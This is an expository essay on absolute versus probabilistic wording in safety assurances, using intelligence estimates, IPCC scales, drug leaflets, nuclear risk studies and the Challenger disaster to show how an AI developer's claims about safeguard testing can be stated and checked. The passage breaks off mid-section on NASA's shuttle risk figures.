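# Absolute and probabilistic language in safety assurances about AI systems

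## What a safety assurance says, and how readers understand it

A safety assurance is a statement by a developer or official that gives other people grounds to believe a system is safe enough. Engineers and governments have made such statements about reactors, rockets and airliners for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies now make them about their models. These assurances appear in regulatory filings, advertising, interviews and system cards, which are documents that companies publish with their models to report tests, limits and safeguards. They concern residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Few of the people who rely on an assurance can test the system themselves, so they depend on the wording and on whatever evidence the speaker supplies.

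A safety assurance usually takes one of three forms. An absolute claim rules out failure, for example by stating that the system "cannot" do something, that a danger is "excluded", or that the error rate is "zero". A verbal probability expresses likelihood in words, such as "very unlikely" or "remote". A numeric claim gives a rate or probability, such as one failure in 100,000 uses.

### One assurance, worded three ways

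Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse requests for instructions on making a nerve agent. The developer could describe the result in any of these sentences:

- Users cannot get nerve-agent instructions from this model.
- Users are very unlikely to get nerve-agent instructions from this model.
- Fewer than one in 100,000 attempts to get nerve-agent instructions from this model succeed.

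A single success disproves the claim that an AI system "cannot" do something. Test results alone never establish the claim, because even after a million failed attempts, the next one might succeed. The developer also needs a reason why success is impossible, for instance that a device with no radio and no cable has no way to send a message.

A single success does not disprove the figure of one in 100,000, but the number of successes over many attempts can be evidence against it. If the figure were correct, only about one in 270 series of 100,000 attempts would contain five or more successes. An outsider who ran one such series and saw five successes would have good reason to reject the figure.

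No result can refute a claim that something is "very unlikely" until someone defines the phrase. Suppose 3% of attempts succeed. The claim was true if the developer meant "under 10%" and false if they meant "under 1%", and a developer who never gave a number can choose whichever meaning suits them after seeing the results.

Assurances about events that happen once or never are harder to check, even when they give a number. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1%, a year without one is little evidence that the figure was right. An outsider can check such forecasts only by collecting many of them and seeing whether events given a 1% chance happen about one time in a hundred.

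### The parts of an assurance

Even the numeric sentence about nerve agents omits most of what a reader needs. A complete assurance has six parts:

- the event, meaning what would count as a failure (would half a recipe count, or a recipe with one wrong step?);
- its severity, or how much harm follows;
- the scope, which is the system version, uses, users, period and kinds of harm that the claim covers;
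- the likelihood of the event within that scope;
- the speaker's confidence, which is how sure the speaker is that the claim is true;
- the evidence.

Readers of a probability statement can disagree about which event it describes. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrote that a "large abrupt transition" in a major system of ocean currents was very unlikely this century. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) point out in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* that two readers may disagree about that sentence because they interpret "large" and "abrupt" differently. They advise authors to define the event as precisely as possible and to use probabilities mainly for unambiguous events.

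Scope matters as much, because a rate is hard to interpret without its unit. One success per 100,000 attempts means 100 successes a year if users make ten million attempts a year. A claim that held for last spring's version of a model, when its users spoke English and it had no access to outside tools, may not hold for this autumn's version if it has outside tools and users who speak other languages.

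Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. Two developers may both estimate that one attack in 1,000 succeeds, the first after an afternoon of testing and the second after a year. They give the same likelihood, but the second has far better grounds for it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets up a separate scale for each. It grades confidence in five steps from "very low" to "very high", according to the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, and warns against reading a grade as a probability. It also asks for a "traceable account" of every key finding, a description of the evidence and judgement behind it that a reader can follow.

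American intelligence analysts work under a stricter rule that bars them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely." The rule is in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Part of the background is the October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, one of several estimates that used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress responded to that estimate and to the September 11 attacks by requiring evaluators to check, among other things, how analysts express uncertainty.

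"The risk is low" and "harm is unlikely" are also different claims. Mastrandrea et al. treat risk as a function of probability and consequence, and the simplest such function multiplies the two. Suppose an accident that would kill a million people has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year. Harm is unlikely, but the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and few people would call that a low risk. Conversely, a fault that delays every user by one second a day is certain to do harm but poses hardly any risk. A developer who writes "low risk" has therefore judged severity as well as likelihood, but a reader who sees only that phrase cannot tell which of the two made the risk low.

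"We found no evidence of X" differs in a similar way from "there is evidence of no X". Anyone who searches and finds nothing can truthfully write "no evidence", however poor the search. How strongly the result counts against X depends on the chance *d* that the search would have found X if X were there. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has some dangerous ability, and runs a test that never gives a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the ability is present falls to (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). That is about 5% if the test detects the ability 95% of the time, but 47% if it detects the ability only 10% of the time, in which case the company has learned almost nothing. The company could truthfully write "we found no evidence" in either case, so a reader needs to know *d*, or at least what the testers did to make sure they would notice the ability.

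### How words came to stand for numbers

People who write for decision-makers have struggled to express probabilities in words since at least the early Cold War. *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent's much-cited essay in the CIA's in-house journal, describes how he encountered the problem as a member of the agency's Board of National Estimates. In March 1951 the Board issued an estimate, NIE 29-51, on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would attack Yugoslavia that year. It concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

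A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the Board had had in mind. Kent said his were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, all of whom had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, with the others in between. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft and a committee of agency heads had approved it, but no one had noticed the disagreement. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the Board had really agreed on any of the earlier ones. The attack never came, but that didn't show whose odds had been better, since everyone on the Board had allowed for that outcome.

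Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, tried to repair the vocabulary. They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible and for which they could give no odds, and they banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct" in front of it. Their first chart for everything else started from eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but these distinctions were far finer than their evidence allowed. The second started from the numbers and had five bands: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6), "probable" (75%, give or take about 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). The bands leave gaps. A 15% chance, for example, falls between "almost certainly not" and "probably not" and has no name.

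Kent also wrote that an American reader who learned that Castro was almost certain not to shoot down a U-2 spy plane should still allow up to a 5% chance that Castro would try.

The chart never became official. Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", reasonably argued that defining words by decree gives language a false precision, and that many readers will take the words in their ordinary sense whatever a glossary says. Kent admitted that they had a point about readers, but he was less patient with writers' motives. In his view, writers, himself included, choose an expression that conveys a meaning but "absolves us completely of the responsibility". *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, found that intelligence people generally agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed widely about other terms.

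Each institution later drew up its own official scale. The table compares the American scale with the IPCC's and the one used by Britain's Defence Intelligence. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) is the source for the British scale.

| Phrase | US intelligence (ODNI) | IPCC (Mastrandrea and colleagues) | UK Defence Intelligence (Ho and colleagues) |
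|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% | under 10% ("highly unlikely") |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% | 15–20% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% | 55–70% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% | 75–85% |

An American analyst would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while a British analyst or a climate scientist would call it "unlikely". The scales also differ in whether their ranges overlap. The IPCC's do, so an event with a chance of one in a million is at once "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%). The American ranges are consecutive, so "very unlikely" starts at 5%, and an analyst should describe anything less likely as "almost no chance" or "remote" (1–5%).

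These scales are coarse at the low end, which matters most for safety claims. The American one stops at 1%, and the IPCC uses a single term, "exceptionally unlikely", for everything below that, whether the chance of a disaster is one in 200 or one in a billion. People who certify dangerous machines need to tell those two apart, though climate scientists and intelligence analysts seldom do. If a developer says "very unlikely" without naming a scale, readers can't tell whether it means up to 10% or up to 20%, and either would be alarming for a catastrophe. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves prefer that authors give an explicit range, such as 90–95%, where they have enough information.

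### How readers take the words

A published scale helps only if readers apply it. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested this with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, who read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant. One group had no guidance. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time with a click. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside every phrase. One saw the IPCC's own range, and the other saw a narrower range within it.

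Among readers without numbers in the text, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely" and more than three times the IPCC's ceiling of 10%. The table alone made almost no difference for this phrase. Of the readers who could consult it, 52% put even their lowest value above 10%, compared with 51% of those who had no table. When numbers appeared beside the words, the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, and the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges fell from 53% to 41% across the four main phrases.

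The wording of the test sentences may have caused part of the confusion, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same phrase. Only one of the three sentences that tested "very unlikely" had a double negative. It said it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent.

Budescu and three co-workers then repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. They kept half of the original design, in which everyone read eight IPCC sentences and was randomly assigned to see the phrases either with the IPCC's table available or with the range printed beside each phrase. According to Budescu's summary of the results, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), readers in every sample placed the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean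 around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works, although the IPCC means at least 90%. Printing the range beside the phrase raised agreement with the IPCC's definitions, narrowed the spread of answers and brought different languages closer together. For the most extreme phrases, it doubled the share of correct readings. *Lost in translation?*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, found a wide difference between the two groups, with the Chinese readings much further from the IPCC's scale and more varied.

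Ho and colleagues tried to improve the scale by basing its boundaries on how American readers understood the four phrases. They tested the redrawn scales on British and Australian readers from the same international survey. With the IPCC's scale, 27% of the British and 25% of the Australian best estimates fell inside the official ranges, even though these readers had the table at hand. With the redrawn scales, between 41% and 50% did. This is a large gain, but at least half of the estimates still fell outside the range the writer meant. In the 2022 review *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel reached a similar conclusion about adding numbers in brackets. They cite a rise in agreement with the IPCC's scale from 28% to 54% and call the result moderate.

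The errors are bigger in medicine. A European Union guideline recommended five terms for how often a drug causes side effects, from "very rare" (fewer than one patient in 10,000) to "very common" (more than one in ten). *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (Berry, Knapp and Raynor, 2002) reports four studies in which more than 750 people estimated their chance of a side effect from words or from figures. The words led to "gross overestimation", and the researchers advised against using them in leaflets until someone had studied how patients interpret them.

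In a later trial of 120 patients taking statins, some read that constipation was a "common" side effect and that pancreatitis was "rare", while others read that these affect 2.5% and 0.04% of users. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a recent review, reports that patients' average estimates were 34.2% for "common" against 8.1% for the figure, and 18% for "rare" against 2.1%. It also lists two web experiments, with 148 and 137 participants, that again found higher estimates from words. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of ten studies, found that estimates from words were higher than those from numbers by an average of 35 percentage points for "common" and 10 for "rare".

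People also have trouble translating frequencies into words. *Risk communication in clinical trials* asked people which of the EU's five terms fitted a given frequency. For a side effect that affects one patient in 4,000, only 24% picked "rare", the term the EU intends, while 34% chose "uncommon".

Giving a number doesn't always prevent misunderstanding. The statin patients who read "0.04%" still put their chance at 2.1% on average, about fifty times too high, and in the studies that *Words or numbers?* pooled, only 9% to 50% of people who saw a figure then gave the right probability. But someone who misremembers a figure can go back and check it, while a patient who took "rare" to mean 18% would find nothing to correct that in a leaflet that gives only the word.

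Probability words also suggest things other than probability. Kent had noticed that calling an important 30% chance "unlikely" conveys a more negative attitude than the writer may intend. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 British residents read forecasts that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Both groups took the chance to be around 20%. When they chose a reason to complete the sentence, 97% of the "unlikely" group chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of the other group. The "unlikely" group was also about twice as likely to think that the scientist speaking disagreed with colleagues. In an earlier study that the paper describes, players of a computer game were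 less ready to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability".

In another of the eight experiments, people were about equally concerned about warming whichever phrase they read. But the landslide result still matters for safety, because it shows that readers can overestimate a probability and yet prepare less for the event. As a partial remedy, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating both the chance of dying and the chance of surviving.

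Vague phrases do have a use, since they let experts sign a common text when they disagree or have too little evidence to justify a figure. Budescu and colleagues grant this, but answer that a statement should be as precise as the evidence behind it. A wide range, such as "between 1% and 20%", shows the uncertainty openly. Dhami and Mandel report that people generally prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers, and that a speaker whose forecast fails can keep more credibility if the forecast was verbal. A developer with strong evidence that a system fails once in 10,000 times conveys little of it by writing "very unlikely", which the median reader in Illinois took to mean one in three. The phrase is safer for a developer with weak evidence, because almost no result could contradict it.

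### What a clean run of tests can support

To give a number, a developer has to estimate a rate from test results. In safety work, testers often attack a safeguard many times without getting through. A small positive success rate could easily produce this result, so it doesn't show that the rate is zero. Developers can more usefully ask how high the true rate could be before a run of failed attacks became surprising.

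Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the smaller this probability. Setting it to 5%, a common threshold for "surprising", and solving for *p* gives:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system doesn't fail in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. The approximation is close even for short runs. For 30 trials it gives 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%.

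Suppose that testers make 3,000 attempts to defeat a safeguard and all of them fail. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1% per attempt. At that rate, a million attempts by the public would produce about 1,000 successes. The true number could be zero, but the tests do not rule out 1,000. The developer can therefore write "at most about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds (95% upper bound, 3,000 attempts)". The evidence does not support "users cannot defeat the safeguard", or even "fewer than one in 100,000", which would require 300,000 attempts without a success. A single success would raise the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts.

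The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above 0.1%, a clean run of 3,000 tests would occur less than one time in twenty. To say "we are 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1%", a developer also needs a view of which rates were plausible before testing.

The calculation rests on two assumptions that often fit AI testing poorly. The first is that the attempts are independent. Testers tend to try variations on a few tricks, and if one variant fails, similar ones will probably fail too. Suppose the 3,000 attempts were 100 methods tried 30 times each, and every repeat of a method had the same result. The testers would then have only 100 independent trials, and the bound would be 3%, thirty times higher.

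The other assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Testers hired for a week differ from a determined attacker with a year, and from a large public that shares what it discovers. Once somebody posts a method that works, most later attempts copy it. The number of past tests cannot show whether they were realistic enough. The developer has to argue that they were, for example in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), and that argument may itself contain a mistake.

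The tested version of the system must also resemble the released one. Developers usually fix the holes that testers find, and each fix changes the system. Suppose testers break through on attempt 2,900, the developer closes the hole, and the next 100 attempts all fail. Only those 100 attempts tested the released version, so the results support a bound of 3%.

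## Nuclear power: from "cannot happen" to "practically eliminated"

A company can attack its own chatbot 3,000 times in an afternoon and count the failures, but nobody can test reactors for major accidents that way. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated for Congress that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts and called the probability of such an accident "exceedingly low", in the range of one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The AEC also admitted that no one knew, or ever would know, the exact figure.

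The industry could safely make some absolute claims. A power reactor cannot explode like an atom bomb, because only 3–5% of the uranium in its fuel is the type needed for a bomb. That claim rests on physics, whereas the chance of a meltdown depends on how often a pump breaks down.

### How engineers calculated the chance of a meltdown

In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a proper estimate. Some 60 people spent three years and about $4 million on it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. The study covered the two types of water-cooled reactor then in commercial use in the United States. None of these reactors had melted its fuel, so Rasmussen's team could not base its estimate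 on past meltdowns. Instead, it took the failure rates of pumps, valves and power lines, which fail often enough to count, and combined them using two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts with a failure, such as a break in a large cooling pipe, and splits in two at each safety system that should respond, with one branch if the system works and one if it fails. In the study's simplified example, four systems should respond to the pipe break: electric power, emergency cooling, removal of radioactivity and the containment building. That gives 16 possible sequences. Engineers then delete the illogical ones. For instance, if the power fails, none of the other systems can run, so the tree doesn't need separate branches for them.

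The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling fails one time in 100. The chance of both is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

Engineers get figures such as the "one time in 100" from a fault tree, which works backwards from a system's failure to its causes. Safety equipment needs alternating current to run it and direct current to control it, so losing either disables it. If each loss has a probability of 0.001, the probability of losing at least one is about 0.002. A plant loses alternating current only if it loses both the outside grid and its own diesel generators, so engineers multiply those two probabilities. They continue down the tree until they reach parts whose failure rates they know.

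Multiplying in this way is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose that each of two backup generators fails one time in 100. If nothing connects them, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if a flood or a maintenance error also disables both one time in 1,000, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000, which is 11 times as often. Rasmussen's team called these common mode failures and spent much of their effort looking for them. They acknowledged that they could not prove they had found every sequence that mattered.

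They estimated the total probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980. They predicted that most melts would kill no one and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant.

Experience alone could not support a figure that low. American reactors of these types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/200, or one in 67 per reactor-year. The team's estimate was 300 times lower, a difference that came entirely from the trees and the data in them.

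### The comparison with meteors

Few people outside the industry read past the twelve-page executive summary. It estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance of a meteor striking an American population centre. It put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles. According to the NRC's history, some AEC officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove reactors safe through such comparisons.

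The comparison covered only deaths soon after an accident because, according to a footnote, the team lacked data on the long-term effects of other disasters. But much of the harm from a reactor accident comes later, as cancer. Another table in the summary described an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year that would cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or roughly 5,000 over thirty years. For 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is one in 10,000 per year, a hundred times the figure that the summary compared with the meteor risk. The table also gave the normal rate in the exposed population, 17,000 cancers a year, and the summary concluded that nobody should be able to detect the increase.

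Notes under the charts gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five in either direction. The NRC left such ranges out of its press release and called the risk "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks".

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, especially about the summary, and in 1977 the commission appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. But they could not tell whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low, and they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the error bands, though they could not say by how much.

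The reviewers found errors in both directions. The team had not accounted for operators' ability to improvise, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a fire in 1975. This omission made reactors look more dangerous than they were. In the other direction, the team had dealt inadequately with common causes of failure, and the reviewers did not believe that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study concluded. The data were often thin, and some of the statistical methods were wrong. No set of event trees can be complete in a mathematical sense, so analysts can only try to show that whatever they left out adds little risk.

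One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote, doubting that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a core melt is "well below the limit set by experience".

The industry's defenders disputed the direction of the study's error more than its size. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's estimates were most likely twelve times too high. Although the company had worked on the study's fault trees, it too concluded that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

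The reviewers called the executive summary a "poor description" of the report. Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was really meant to assure the public that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should never have appeared as part of the study. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the commission's response on 18 January. The commissioners withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said they no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. They told their staff to include a copy of the Lewis review whenever they sent out the study. Anyone who compared reactors with other hazards had to mention the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of trusting risk estimates far lower than experience could confirm. The staff could still use the method to rank accidents and compare designs.

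Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The reactor had shut down after losing its normal supply of cooling water, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The containment held and little radioactivity escaped. Lewis and colleagues had noted the finding by Rasmussen's team that shutdown events, small leaks and human errors contributed heavily to the risk, and had pointed out that the NRC's research and regulation had not caught up with it. All three played a part at Three Mile Island, so Rasmussen's study had correctly identified important sources of risk, whether or not its estimate of the total risk was sound.

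### Kalkar: why a court refused to demand certainty

While Lewis's group was finishing its review, judges in Germany were considering whether the law could require certainty instead of an estimate. The owner of a farm within a mile of a planned reactor at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia, had sued to have the reactor's licence revoked. The reactor was a fast breeder, which produces plutonium as it runs. German law allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete rules for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to a higher court.

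The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). It held that the law did not accept any residual damage from a reactor, but did let officials license one even if they could not exclude future damage with absolute certainty. Nuklearia's *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a leaflet from a pro-nuclear association, quotes the central passage in German. The judges refused to require a rule that excludes every danger to basic rights, because this would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out state approval for almost any use of technology. Officials must instead rely on estimates guided by "practical reason" (*praktische Vernunft*). The court considered uncertainties beyond the threshold of practical reason inescapable, and held that all citizens have to bear them as a burden of life in society.

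One objection to the second reason is that a state could ban breeder reactors and still license bridges. The judges partly answered this with a sliding scale, under which the acceptable probability falls as the possible harm grows. But they attached no figures to the scale and left officials to decide which risks to accept. In a lecture printed in *Technische Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek and colleagues, 1981), Ernst Benda, then the court's president, said that citizens have no basic right to a life without risk but can demand that the state minimise it. He said it was extremely controversial where to draw the line between risks that the state must guard against and those that citizens must tolerate.

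German lawyers use "residual risk" more narrowly than engineers do. In the Kalkar ruling, the term means only the risk beyond practical reason that the public has to accept.

The court's later wording is no clearer. In 2010 it ruled on experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and set a standard for disasters "of apocalyptic proportions". Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?*, translates the standard on one page as requiring that such a disaster be "effectively eliminated" according to current science, and on another that it be "completely ruled out". An engineer who estimated the chance at one in a billion could claim to meet the first version but not the second.

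### Japan's safety myth

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled most of its emergency generators. The cores of three reactors melted. Rasmussen's team would have recognised the loss of the generators as a common mode failure, because a single wave disabled machines that were supposed to back each other up.

A Japanese parliamentary commission, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the disaster "manmade" in its 2012 report. It found that the plant's operator, TEPCO, and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the site. The regulators had told power companies that they did not need to plan for a long blackout, because one was improbable and other safeguards existed. According to the commission, the regulators were reluctant to write new rules because they had committed themselves so firmly to the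 idea that nuclear plants were safe. TEPCO opposed new rules because they would interfere with operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear organisation, reached a similar view in its 2015 report on the accident. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, wrote that a major factor was the widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". Operators accepted the assumption, and neither regulators nor the government challenged it.

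An absolute promise can have this effect because every improvement seems to contradict it. If a company has told a town that its plant cannot have a severe accident, it will struggle to explain why it now wants a higher sea wall. If it had instead given the town a figure of one in 20,000, it could present the wall as a way to reach one in 50,000. Japan had other obstacles too, since safety work costs money and can keep a plant idle, and the main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The NRC's slow response to its own study showed that publishing a number does not guarantee prompt action.

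In 2011, after Fukushima, the German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor in the country by the end of 2022, although Germany had had no accident of its own. An ethics commission had advised the government that Fukushima had changed people's perception of nuclear risk, though not the risk itself, partly because the accident had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. The Kalkar judges had told citizens to bear the residual risk of nuclear power, but they had also told parliament to reconsider if circumstances changed. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) found the 2011 law mostly compatible with the constitution.

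### The prediction and the record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about a quarter of them in the United States. At the 1975 estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number worldwide is one. The usual count is three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with five melted cores. The last column of the table shows how often at least that many would occur if the estimate were right and the melts were independent.

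| What is counted | Reactor-years (approximate) | Expected melts | Observed | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors up to Three Mile Island | 400 | 0.02 | 1 | 2% |
| US reactors to date | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| World, by accident | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| World, by reactor core | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |

The bottom row is weaker evidence against the estimate than it looks, because the same wave caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so they are not independent events. Counting accidents instead of cores avoids this problem, and the result casts some doubt on the estimate without refuting it. The top row also overstates the case against the estimate, because its observation period ends at the moment of an accident.

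Five core melts in 20,000 reactor-years is a rate of one in 4,000, and three is about one in 6,700. If the summary's factor of five also applied to the core-melt estimate, the estimate would range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. Both rates would fall within that range, at the pessimistic end.

Which accidents are counted matters as much as the arithmetic. Rasmussen's team did not study reactors of Chernobyl's design, so a strict test would leave that accident out. Counts that include partial melts in early experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, are higher. Even Three Mile Island is a doubtful match, because the team assumed that any melting would become a complete melt. Reactors have also changed since 1975, partly in response to these accidents, so an average over fifty years describes no particular plant. Rasmussen's team warned against applying their figure to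 the reactors of the year 2000.

### What "practically eliminated" means

The IAEA's design standard for nuclear plants no longer relies on the claim that severe accidents cannot happen. It requires designers to plan for a melted core and to ensure that conditions that could lead to a large or early release of radioactivity are "practically eliminated". A condition meets this standard if it is physically impossible or if it can be considered, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely to arise.

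The definition improves on "excluded". It applies to particular conditions, such as an explosion that breaks open the containment, not to accidents in general. It does not imply that all of these conditions are impossible. It also requires confidence that they are unlikely, so a designer cannot meet it with a tiny estimate based on guesswork.

"Practically eliminated" can mean either "physically impossible" or "extremely unlikely", which are very different claims. Engineers can say that it is physically impossible for a reactor to explode like an atom bomb. "Extremely unlikely" expresses a probability in words, with no figure attached, whereas aviation regulators put a figure on "extremely improbable". A member of the public who hears that a danger has been "eliminated" cannot tell which claim the designer is making. If "extremely unlikely" included probabilities as high as 1% per reactor-year,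 the upper limit of the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely", the world's more than 400 reactors could have about four such accidents every year.

Leaving the number out is defensible. Given a fixed limit, engineers may adjust their assumptions until the estimate falls below it. Lewis and colleagues wanted analysts with poor data to state the limits of their knowledge, without pressure to quantify what they could not. If "extremely unlikely" means one in a million per reactor-year, supporting that claim from a clean record alone would require three million reactor-years without such an event, or about 7,000 years with today's reactors. Designers therefore have to rely on models, and *NUREG-1150*, a later NRC risk assessment, includes a note advising caution about any core-damage estimate below one in 100,000 per reactor-year because of remaining uncertainties in the method.

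These are reasons to give a wide range and explain it, not to use a word that suggests zero. A designer who has shown that an event is physically impossible can name the law of physics that prevents it. A designer who has shown only that it is extremely unlikely could write: "We estimate the chance of an early release at between one in 100,000 and one in ten million per reactor-year. The estimate comes from models and does not cover sabotage."

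## The Space Shuttle and airliners: one in 100,000 and one in a billion

Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to count, so they built their estimate from the failure rates of parts. NASA had a flight record to consult for the Space Shuttle, which launched with two solid-fuel booster rockets. Rockets of that kind had flown nearly 2,900 times and failed 121 times, or about once in 25 flights. NASA's managers nevertheless put the chance of losing a Shuttle at one in 100,000.

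On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. An O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the boosters, had failed. Richard Feynman, a physicist, served on the presidential commission that investigated. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at roughly one in 100, while managers put it at roughly one in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

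### How NASA reached one in 100,000

The engineers' figure came largely from counting failures in the booster record, which Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had compiled. Many of the 121 failures involved new designs on their first few flights, so Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. Careful inspection might bring that below one in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach one in 1,000 with the technology of the time. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so the risk per flight was double these rates.

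NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. NASA stated in a 1985 safety analysis that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to one or that it ought to be.

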